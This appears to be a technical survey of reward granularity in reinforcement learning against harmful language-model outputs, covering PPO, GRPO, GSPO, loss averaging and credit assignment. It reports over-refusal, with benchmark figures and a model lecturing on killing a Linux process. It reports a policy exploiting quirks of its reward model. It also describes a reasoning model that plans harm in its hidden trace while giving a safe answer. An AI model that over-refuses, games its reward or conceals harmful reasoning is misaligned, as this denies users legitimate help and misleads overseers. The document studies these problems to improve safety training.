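# Instance-Level, Sequence-Level and Token-Level Rewards in Reinforcement Learning Against Harmful Language Model Outputs

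## How reinforcement learning suppresses harmful and false outputs

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then train it on sample answers so that it follows instructions. The resulting model is fluent, but it makes things up and often helps with requests it should refuse. In the reinforcement learning stage, developers train the model using answers it has written itself. A scorer grades each answer, and training makes well-graded text more likely and badly graded text less likely.

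A reward can score a whole answer, each sentence or each token. This choice, called the reward granularity, affects how precisely training can trace a harmful or false answer to particular words. The usual set-up, as Lambert (2025) describes it in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a whole-response reward, which gives the entire answer one score.

### Sampling, scoring, updating

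Reinforcement learning grew up around robots and games, and its vocabulary takes some translating. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, set out the standard translation. The state is the prompt plus whatever tokens the model has written so far. The action is the next token. The policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability, is the language model itself. Adding the chosen token to the text produces the next state, so all the chance in the process lies in the model's own choice of tokens. Writing continues until the model emits an end marker or hits a length limit, and the finished text is one sampled response. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

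$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before that token. Training can make a response less likely only by lowering the probability of some of its tokens, and a single score for the whole response does not indicate which ones.

A round of training goes like this:

1. The current model writes one or more responses to a prompt. Two responses to the same prompt usually differ, because the model draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities.
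2. A scorer gives each response a number.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that tokens from better-than-expected responses become more probable and tokens from worse-than-expected ones less so.

Each round of training starts from the model as adjusted in the previous one. Yang and colleagues sort the scorers of a model's outputs into three kinds: a reward model trained on labelled preferences, a fixed rule (such as checking an answer against the known solution or running code against its tests), and a second language model acting as judge. Rules work well in mathematics, but harm can seldom be checked against a known answer, so safety training relies heavily on reward models and judges.

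The best-known recipe for a reward model comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They showed labellers between four and nine responses to one prompt and had the labellers rank them. They broke each ranking into pairs and trained a network to output a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and response, such that

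$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response, and a lead of two points 88%. Only differences between scores carry meaning.

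A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of their labellers and tested them on others. The models picked the response that the new labellers preferred 69.6% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which labellers agreed with each other. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats granularity as one of four separate dimensions of reward design, alongside how the reward is built, its format, and whether it is explicit. A fine-grained reward can still rest on worse judgments than a coarse one.

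### The objective and its brake

Because the scorer is imperfect, developers do not let the model chase the score without limit. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from a training set $D$ and responses $y$ generated by the policy $\pi$. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. It equals the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's responses, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The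 coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference model. Lambert reports that most implementations as of 2026 still use this KL penalty.

In an Anthropic experiment that Lambert reproduces, Bai and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and tracked its score on the second. At first, both scores rose together. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second because the policy had begun to exploit quirks of the first model.

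The objective also has an exact solution, which makes the word "suppress" precise. The ideal policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two responses to the same prompt, one harmful and one harmless, that the reference model writes equally often. Suppose the harmful one scores two points lower and $\beta$ is 0.5. The ideal policy then writes it $e^{4}$, or about 55, times less often than the harmless one. With $\beta$ at 1 the factor is only about 7. In neither case does the harmful response disappear, since a finite penalty never takes a probability to zero. The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If the scorer rates a polite "no" two points above a useful answer to a harmless question, the "no" becomes 55 times likelier relative to that answer. Real training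 only approaches this optimum, but it moves in that direction.

### PPO and GRPO

A score of 6 is good on a prompt where the model usually gets 3, but poor on one where it usually gets 9. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the score minus the expected score. The two most widely used algorithms today differ in how they estimate the expected score.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, called a value model, to predict the reward. This network is usually another copy of the language model. At each token, it uses the text so far to estimate the reward the response will end up with after KL deductions. Lambert gives the example of a response that earns 0.73. The value model predicts 0.45 at the first token shown, and its predictions rise through 0.62 and 0.71 to 0.73 at the last. In the simplest version of PPO, the advantage at each token is the final reward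 minus the prediction, so the first token gets +0.28 and the last gets 0. The tokens therefore receive different updates, even though the reward is a single number for the whole response. Researchers disagree about how well a value model can do this for language.

PPO also limits the size of each step. It compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability when the model wrote the response, and it stops pushing that probability in the wanted direction once it has changed by more than a set limit. If the limit is 20%, PPO stops pushing down the probability of a token with a negative advantage once it has fallen below 80% of its old value. This keeps one bad score from badly damaging the model and spreads suppression over many rounds.

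Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops the value model and saves the memory it would take up. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the group supplies the expectation. For response $i$ with score $r_i$ the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

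where std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the mean. Take four responses with scores of 10, 4, 4 and 2. Their mean is 5. The squared distances from it are 25, 1, 1 and 9, which average 9, so the standard deviation is 3.

| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +5 | +1.67 |
| B | 4 | −1 | −0.33 |
| C | 4 | −1 | −0.33 |
| D | 2 | −3 | −1.00 |

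Every token of response A gets +1.67 and every token of D gets −1.00, whatever the individual words contributed. B and C may be decent answers, but training makes them less likely because their rewards are below the group average. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on how one computes the standard deviation. Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which here would shrink A's advantage to +1.44.

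If all the responses in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When scores differ, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies rare outcomes. With pass-or-fail scores, the case written out in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a single failure in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65, while the seven passing responses get +0.38 each. If four of the eight failed, each failure would get only −1. A model that rarely misbehaves is therefore penalized heavily when it does, and just as heavily when the scorer fails a response by mistake.

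### Harm, refusal and over-refusal

These methods depend on someone being able to recognise a harmful output. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers to mark whether a response was "potentially harmful", but stopped because the labellers had to guess how somebody might use the text. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent or sexual content or denigrated a protected group. Most later benchmarks list forbidden behaviours in advance and define a harmful output as text that carries out one of them.

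A refusal is a response in which the model declines the request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes full refusal from partial refusal, where the model declines but then answers anyway, or answers only in part. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A common example, which Lambert quotes, is a model that responds to a question about how to kill a Linux process with a lecture on harming living beings.

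Five collections of prompts come up again and again, the first two for harm and the rest for over-refusal:

- HarmBench: Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) list 510 harmful behaviours, and a classifier judges in what percentage of test cases the model's output shows the behaviour.
- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale*, is mainly training material: 262,000 prompt–response pairs that set harmful requests, plain or disguised, against benign ones that look similar.
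- XSTest has 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and 200 unsafe counterparts; its creators graded the responses by hand.
- OR-Bench: Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into 80,000 safe ones, picked out about 1,000 that strong models still refuse, and added 600 toxic prompts as a check.
- FalseReject: Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) offer 16,000 harmless but toxic-looking prompts in 44 categories, of which 1,100, screened by human annotators, form the test set.

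The unsafe counterparts are needed because a model that answers everything would score perfectly on the safe prompts alone. HarmBench has the opposite problem, since a model could score perfectly on it by refusing everything. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones, so a drop in harmful outputs is hard to interpret without the refusal rate on harmless requests. FalseReject also gives credit for safe partial compliance, in which a response engages with the request but avoids the dangerous part. The choice of measure can change a result considerably. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5% of the test prompts, but 99.7% of its responses counted as useful once partial compliance was included.

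Refusal rates from different benchmarks are not directly comparable either. Zhang and colleagues ran the same set of models on several benchmarks and found average refusal rates of 12% on XSTest, 6% on OR-Bench and 40% on FalseReject. Part of that gap comes from how they built FalseReject, keeping only prompts that at least one model had refused. Refusal rates also depend on the system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. Röttger and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of their safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it, with no change to the model's weights.

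### Factual error and abstention

A factual error is a false statement about the world or, when the task supplies a text, a statement the text does not support. Ouyang and colleagues measured both. On tasks with a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. They tested statements about the world with TruthfulQA, a question set on which human raters judged whether each answer was true and, separately, whether it was also informative. The gain on toxicity was smaller, with about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, and only when the prompt asked for respectful language. Labellers had put helpfulness first during training, even for potentially harmful requests, so the content of the reward may partly explain the smaller gain.

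The separate rating for informativeness detects abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as in "I don't know". Abstention differs from refusal, in which the model withholds an answer whether or not it could give a reliable one. When the researchers instructed their models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the models trained with reinforcement learning tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 more often stated falsehoods confidently. This is an improvement unless the model over-abstains by saying "I don't know" to questions it could have answered correctly. Measuring over-abstention requires some evidence of what the model could have answered.

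### From one score to many

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game players using a reward learned from human comparisons, and the first applications to language models followed in 2019. InstructGPT made scoring the whole response standard in 2022, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method. From 2023 researchers began to score parts of a response. Lightman and colleagues had people grade each step of a mathematical solution, and others soon replaced the human graders with automatic estimates. Longer outputs were another reason to score parts. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical response in the InstructGPT period at around 500 tokens, whereas DeepSeek-R1 averages some 23,000 on hard competition problems, with the whole output scored only as right or wrong. Zhang counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026,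 for working out which parts of an output earned its score. The survey lists 21 of them under reasoning, 31 under agents that act over many turns and 4 under systems of several agents, with no separate category for harm.

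## What counts as an instance, a sequence, a segment and a token

Researchers use at least five names for a single score for a model's whole output. In *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call it an "instance-level reward", while most other researchers call it a sequence-level, response-level, holistic or outcome reward. Chen, Zhou and colleagues observe that most reinforcement learning against harmful and mistaken outputs relies on this score. They propose token-level scores instead, which they get from a model that rewrites wrong solutions with as few edits as possible.

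### One score under several names

The definitions behind these names agree closely. *MT-RewardTree*, a 2025 work on machine translation (*MT-RewardTree* (2025)), equates "sequence-level" reward modelling with outcome reward modelling: the model gets one number once the full response exists. Ji and colleagues call the same arrangement "response-level" and class it as a "general" reward. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) uses "response-level" for the labels that train the scorer and "outcome reward" for the score that comes out. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives it no special name and describes a single number for the full sequence, which arrives with the end marker. All of them amount to

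$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the score for the whole response and $T$ is the position of its last token. The formula has a slot for every token, which can make it look like a token-level reward, but it contains only one judgment. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out, the sum of the rewards still to come is then $R(x,y)$ at every position, so the first token and the last have the same return. A token-level reward fills the slots with separate judgments. In the version that Ji and colleagues write out, a good token gets +1, a bad one −1 and a neutral one 0.

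Names for scores on parts of a response are less settled. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* places a "process reward" on the last token of each reasoning step, but *MT-RewardTree* counts token-level rewards as a form of process reward, and *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* uses the term for a score on any opening stretch of the response. A segment can be a sentence, a reasoning step or any unit a splitting rule produces. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) uses entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, to split text into segments that each carry meaning, which single tokens often don't. In one of the paper's examples, a token-level reward model gave a high score to only some of the letters in the word "Truths".

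### When an instance is not a sequence

When a chatbot answers one question, the instance, the sequence and the response are the same text. They can differ for an agent, which is a model that uses tools over many turns to carry out a task. Zhang divides an agent's episode into turns, turns into segments, and segments into tokens, and cites software agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. The instance could be the whole episode, with each turn a separate sequence.

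Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, train a model that types shell commands for up to six turns. Each attempt at a task receives one return at the end. Su and Wen convert this return into a separate advantage for each turn, partly by comparing attempts that issued similar commands at the same point. They then apply what they call a sequence-level update, in which the "sequence" is the response at a single turn rather than the whole task.

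"Instance-specific" causes a different confusion, because it usually describes the content of the reward. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use tools safely, with an "instance-specific rubric", a list of yes-or-no criteria, for each training task. One criterion might require the agent to call a particular tool. The criteria cover tool choice, tool inputs, the final reply and helpfulness, and a weighted average turns them into one number for a trajectory of up to four turns. GRPO uses that number like any other whole-output score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) likewise has a language model write criteria for each question. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) calls such lists "sample-wise rubrics" and also combines the weighted criteria into one score for the final response.

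Loye and colleagues describe their rewards as fine-grained, which is true of their content, but their rubric gives only one score per trajectory. Two of the alternatives they tested also gave one score per trajectory and also used GRPO. One was a simple rule that checked whether the agent refused and which tools it called. The other was a binary verdict from a separate safety model. On Qwen3-8B, the average risk score across four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 24.2% with the rule, 26.0% with the safety model and 15.9% with the rubric. Granularity was the same in all three, so it cannot explain the rubric's advantage. That advantage was much smaller on the larger Qwen3-14B, where the average risk score was 24.8% with the rubric and 26.4% with the rule.

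### Judging, crediting and averaging

Even when everyone agrees on what the response is, "sequence-level" and "token-level" can describe three different choices:

- The unit judged is the stretch of text that gets its own score. This is reward granularity in the strict sense.
- The unit credited is the stretch of text whose tokens share one advantage.
- The unit averaged determines how much each response and each token counts when the algorithm combines them into one update.

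GRPO applies both judgment and credit to the whole response, but it calculates the training loss (the quantity being minimized) token by token. A paper can therefore report a "token-level loss" without using token-level rewards. PPO uses a value model to assign credit to each token, even when the judgment covers the whole response.

The third choice gets the least attention. Suppose a group contains $G$ responses, response $i$ has $n_i$ tokens, and $c_{i,t}$ is the contribution of its token at position $t$. Two common ways to combine the contributions are

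$$J_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \left(\frac{\sum_t c_{i,t}}{n_i}\right) \qquad\qquad J_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t c_{i,t}}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Sequence averaging, the original GRPO rule, averages the token losses within each response and then across responses, so every response counts equally. Token averaging takes one mean over the tokens of all responses, so each response counts in proportion to its length.

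The four responses in the earlier group had advantages of +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00, which add up to zero. If the first three responses run to 100 tokens each and the last to 900, the upward and downward pushes still balance under sequence averaging. Under token averaging, the downward push is almost six times the upward one, because the long bad response supplies most of the tokens. *EviRover* (2026) makes the same objection for agents, whose trajectories vary so much in length that a few very long ones can dominate an update.

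Sequence averaging gives each token in the 900-token response a ninth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training tricks for reasoning models, reports the criticism that this penalizes long wrong answers too lightly and gives short correct ones larger updates. A single line of code can determine which averaging method is used. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes two runs, identical except for this choice, in which one model drifts towards concise answers and the other learns to ramble.

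In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the rules directly by training two small models on two sets of mathematics problems and changing only the averaging. On Qwen3-1.7B, sequence averaging finished with higher average accuracy on both training sets (44.8% against 43.6%, and 46.1% against 43.5%). On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, token averaging reached a higher peak on both, by 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points. They argue that token averaging does badly when good and bad responses differ a lot in length, and that sequence averaging does badly when lengths vary widely overall. They propose averaging over tokens separately within the good responses and within the bad ones, then weighting the two results by the number of responses in each group. This usually matched or beat the other rules, again by small margins.

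A length gap is likely in safety training, since a refusal is often a few sentences long and a harmful answer can run to pages. Token averaging would then push against the harmful answer harder than it pushes towards the refusal. Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on mathematics, so their results don't show how much this matters for refusals.

### GuardPO: one safety decision, many tokens

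*HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in training a guard model, which reads a log of an AI agent's actions, writes a rationale and ends with a verdict of safe or unsafe. Each response is one safety decision, but under token averaging a response with a 300-token rationale has about five times the weight of one with a 50-token rationale, if each verdict takes 12 tokens.

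Their method, Guard Policy Optimization (GuardPO), starts with an ordinary whole-response reward. A correct verdict earns +1, a wrong one −1, and a malformed output gets a separate penalty. Subtracting the batch average gives the advantage, which every token in the response shares. The change comes in the averaging. GuardPO takes the mean loss over the rationale and, separately, the mean loss over the last 12 tokens, where the verdict is. It adds the two means, counting the verdict's twice:

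$$L_i = M_i(\text{rationale}) + 2\,M_i(\text{verdict})$$

Here $M_i$ is the mean token loss over the named part of response $i$. The final loss averages $L_i$ over all responses. Feng and colleagues prove that repeating every rationale token any number of times leaves the response's contribution unchanged. The formula also changes how weight is divided within the response. With a 300-token rationale, the verdict region has about 4% of the response's weight under token averaging and 67% under GuardPO.

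Starting from a guard that had supervised training on sample answers, GuardPO raised accuracy from 80.5% to 90.9% on a test of 800 logs from four agent programs. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.2 points on three outside benchmarks and fell from 90.4% to 89.6% on a fourth, R-Judge. Feng and colleagues report no run that used the same rewards with token averaging, so the ten-point gain measures the effect of the whole reinforcement learning stage, and it is unclear how much the averaging rule contributed.

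### Sequence-level importance ratios

"Sequence-level" can also describe a correction for stale data. Developers often have the model write a large batch of responses and then use them for several updates. By the second update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses. Algorithms compensate with an importance ratio, which is the current probability of a piece of text divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO computes one ratio per token.

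Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that this is a misuse of the technique. Importance ratios correct a mismatch on average, over many samples, but each position in a response offers only one sampled token. The token ratios therefore add noise, which builds up over long responses and can make training collapse. The Alibaba team's principle is that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Their algorithm, GSPO, computes one ratio for the response:

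$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the response, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The expression is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and GSPO applies it equally to every token.

GSPO also applies the limit on step size to whole responses. Suppose a 200-token harmful answer has a negative advantage, and earlier updates have halved the probability of one token while leaving the rest unchanged. With the settings in the paper, GRPO drops that token from the update because its ratio of 0.5 is below the limit of 0.8, and keeps the other 199. GSPO's ratio for the response is $0.5^{1/200}$, or about 0.9965, which is below its tighter limit of 0.9997, so it drops all 200 tokens. In the paper's experiments, GSPO discarded roughly a hundred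 times as many tokens as GRPO but learned faster on mathematics and programming.

GSPO does not identify which tokens are responsible for a score. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes it for treating an entire reasoning trace as a single unit. The Alibaba team offers a variant, GSPO-token, that keeps the response-level ratio but lets each token have its own advantage, so the correction and the credit can use different units.

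The matching principle also turns out to be less strict than it sounds. Five months later, an overlapping group at Alibaba, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, showed that a token-level objective can legitimately optimize a whole-response reward. Write each token's ratio as $1+\delta_t$. The ratio for the response, before any adjustment for length, is the product of these terms, and when the $\delta_t$ are small

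$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

The right-hand side treats tokens separately. If the probability of each of 200 tokens rises by 0.1%, the product is 1.221 and the approximation is 1.2. If each rises by 1%, the product is 7.3 and the approximation is 3. The approximation is therefore accurate only while the model stays close to the one that wrote the responses. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, a basic method with token-level ratios was the most stable option when each batch was used for only one update.

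### Two test cases

Consider a 200-token answer in which one 20-token sentence gives a dangerous instruction. With a whole-response reward, the judge gives the answer one low score and GRPO lowers the probability of all 200 tokens, 180 of them harmless. Sentence-level rewards can limit the penalty to the 20 tokens of the dangerous sentence, and token-level rewards could narrow it to the few words that make the instruction dangerous. The penalty on each token also depends on how the loss is averaged. If the model pads the same answer to 400 tokens, sequence averaging halves the weight of each dangerous token, while token averaging gives every token in the batch the same weight.

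The second case is a reasoning model that works out a harmful plan in its reasoning trace and then gives the user a safe answer. A judge that reads only the answer will score it well. If GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token the model wrote, it reinforces the harmful trace. A judge that reads both parts may give a low score, which makes the safe answer less likely along with the trace. A paper could call either set-up a "sequence-level reward", although the judge in the first reads only a segment. GuardPO works like the first set-up: its reward depends only on the verdict but is also credited to the rationale. Scoring the trace and the answer separately avoids both problems, provided that each score is applied only to its own tokens.

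| Unit that gets its own score | Common synonyms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | Episode-level, trajectory-level; sometimes instance-level | One safety score for an agent's tool calls and final reply together |
| One turn of a trajectory | Turn-level, step-level; sometimes sequence-level | A score for one shell command |
| Whole response | Instance-level, sequence-level, response-level, holistic, outcome, general | One harmfulness score for the 200-token answer |
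| Segment | Sentence-level, step-level, process | A separate score for each sentence, with a low one for the dangerous sentence |
| Token | Token-level, per-token; sometimes process | A separate score for each word piece, with low ones for the words that make the instruction dangerous |

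## Credit assignment when one score covers the whole response

When one score covers the whole response, one dangerous sentence can penalize all 200 tokens of an answer. Over many responses, training rewards a harmless token about as often as it penalizes it, so the misplaced penalties mostly cancel out. However, a single score is a less precise signal, so the model needs more responses to learn the same thing.

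### Why one score multiplies every token

Leave the KL penalty aside, and let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights. Training tries to raise the average score

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ is the change in the weights that raises this average fastest. The score $R$ does not depend on the weights, only the probabilities do, and for any probability $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. Therefore

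$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

The probability of a response is a product over its $T$ tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one token more likely at its position, and the same $R$ multiplies all $T$ terms. Zhang describes giving every token the same credit as "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories".

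An algorithm can subtract from the multiplier $R$ any number that depends only on the text before token $t$ without changing the expected gradient. This works because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over those tokens, weighted by their probabilities, is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. Training can therefore use advantages in place of raw scores.

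### Opposite updates to the same words

A common objection to whole-response rewards is that they give the same text conflicting training signals. Suppose two responses open with the same sentence, but only one turns harmful. Training makes the shared sentence less likely because of the harmful response and more likely because of the other.

The individual pushes do contradict each other, but their average does not. Take one token after one particular opening and average over everything the model might write next. The multiplier becomes the expected score once that token is in place. Subtract the expected score from just before the token, and what remains is

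$$A_t = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, y_{\le t}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, y_{<t}]$$

On average, a single score for the whole response gives each token the same credit that a perfect token-level judge of that score would give. If a token doesn't change the expected score, the upward and downward pushes on its probability cancel. If harm follows more often after this token than after the alternatives, the average push is downward, as it should be. Individual updates are noisy, however.

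A small example shows how much noise a single score for the whole response can add to the gradient. Suppose a model is equally likely to open with "Sure" or "Well", and the opener has no effect on whether the response is harmless (+1) or harmful (−1), which are also equally likely. A single weight $\theta$ controls the opener, with the probability of "Sure" equal to $\sigma(\theta)$. The gradient of the opener's log-probability is then +0.5 for "Sure" and −0.5 for "Well". Multiplying it by the score gives an update of +0.5 or −0.5 for each response, although the correct update is zero. The average over 100 responses is typically off by 0.05, and the average over 10,000 by 0.005.

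Longer responses make the gradient estimate noisier. With scores of +1 and −1, the expected squared size of one response's gradient estimate equals the sum of the expected squared sizes of its token terms, because the cross terms average to zero. If the terms are of similar size, responses ten times as long require about ten times as many samples to keep the noise at the same level. In the 200-token answer, only five or six tokens may have made it dangerous, and the rest contribute mostly noise.

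The cancellation holds for the plain gradient, but common algorithms modify that gradient. Sequence averaging divides each response's contribution by its length. For example, two openers might each lead to harmless and harmful answers equally often, with an advantage of +1 for harmless answers and −1 for harmful ones. All answers have 100 tokens except the harmful ones after opener B, which have 900. The average multiplier on the opener's gradient is then zero for A but $(1/100 - 1/900)/2$, or about +0.004, for B. Training therefore favours B because its harmful answers are longer, and more data does not correct this. Token averaging over a large batch avoids the problem by dividing every contribution by the same total.

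### A toxicity score over four sentences

The noise shrinks if the algorithm can identify which part of a response changed the score. Suppose a toxicity classifier scores the prompt alone at 0, then scores the text after each of the response's four sentences at 0.05, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.60. The whole-response reward is the negative of the final score, −0.60. Subtracting each score from the one before it gives sentence rewards of −0.05, 0, −0.55 and 0, a scheme researchers have used in detoxification experiments. These rewards add up to −0.60 because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. In general, the sum is the prompt-only score, which is constant for a given prompt and zero here, minus the final score.

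| Sentence | Toxicity after it | Sentence reward | Rewards from here on | Expected final toxicity after it | One-step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.60 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.55 | 0.20 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.55 | −0.55 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

A sentence cannot change the rewards that came before it, so the algorithm can credit each sentence with only the rewards from that sentence on. The fourth sentence is then no longer penalized for the third. The first two still receive −0.60 and −0.55, because the third sentence's penalty comes after them.

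Clearing the harmless sentences of blame requires a value estimate, such as the one from PPO's value model. Suppose responses to this prompt have an average toxicity of 0.20, and the expected toxicity moves to 0.22, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.60 after each of four sentences. A sentence's one-step advantage is its own reward plus the change in the rewards still expected, so the third sentence gets −0.40 and the others get almost nothing. Subtracting the earlier expectation from the actual outcome would still give the first three sentences −0.40, −0.38 and −0.40. The one-step advantage avoids this by also replacing the actual outcome with the one expected after each sentence.

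The last column no longer depends on the prefix readings. It contains only the changes in expected final toxicity, with the sign reversed, and a single reward of −0.60 at the end of the response would have produced the same four numbers. Splitting the score gains nothing when the value model is accurate, but it helps when the value model is poor or when there is none, as in GRPO.

### Which splits leave the best policy unchanged

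Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add certain extra rewards without changing which policy is best. The extra reward has to be the change in some function of the state, called a potential. Without discounting of later rewards, which is the usual setting for language models, it is

$$F_t = \Phi(x, y_{\le t}) - \Phi(x, y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi$ can be any function of the text so far, with the convention that it is zero for a finished response. Summed over the response, the extra rewards telescope to $-\Phi(x)$. Every response to the prompt gets the same adjustment, so their ranking cannot change. The KL-penalized optimum does not change either, since the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ absorbs the shift.

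Prefix differences are a case of this. With the prefix score as the potential, adding $F_t$ to a whole-response reward that arrives at the last token gives exactly the sentence rewards in the table.

Part scores that do not telescope give the model a different goal. If we used the prefix readings themselves as penalties instead of their differences, the response in the table would receive a total penalty of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.30. The total would be only 0.75 if the same harm came in the last sentence, so the model would learn to put the harm last. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this result. Maximizing the total of the steps' advantages, under any policy, leads to the same best policy as maximizing the original score. In text generation, a step's advantage is the change in expected score from one prefix to the next.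 Maximizing the total of the steps' expected final scores, known as Q-values, can lead to a worse policy. In a case they construct, the resulting policy falls short of the best by at least a third of the score range.

Scoring each sentence separately and adding the scores also changes the training goal. If each harmless sentence earns 0.1 and each harmful one loses 0.55, a ten-sentence answer with one harmful sentence scores 0.35, which beats the 0.30 for a harmless three-sentence answer. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) describes the same mismatch for chains of reasoning in which one wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time averages 99 correct steps in a 100-step chain, but only 37% of its chains are entirely correct.

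If one dangerous sentence is enough to make a response dangerous, the right objective is the whole-response score, not the sum of sentence scores. But the sum is easier to learn from. Emadi calculates that with 100 steps and 95% accuracy on each, the gradient for "all steps correct" is about 0.006 times the size of the gradient for "number of steps correct". Emadi proposes starting with the sum and shifting weight to the all-correct objective as the model improves. Designers may sometimes prefer the sum anyway, since two dangerous sentences can be worse than one.

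### Getting token credit out of an existing reward model

Reward redistribution divides a whole-response score among the tokens without collecting new judgments. The methods differ in what they use to calculate each token's share.

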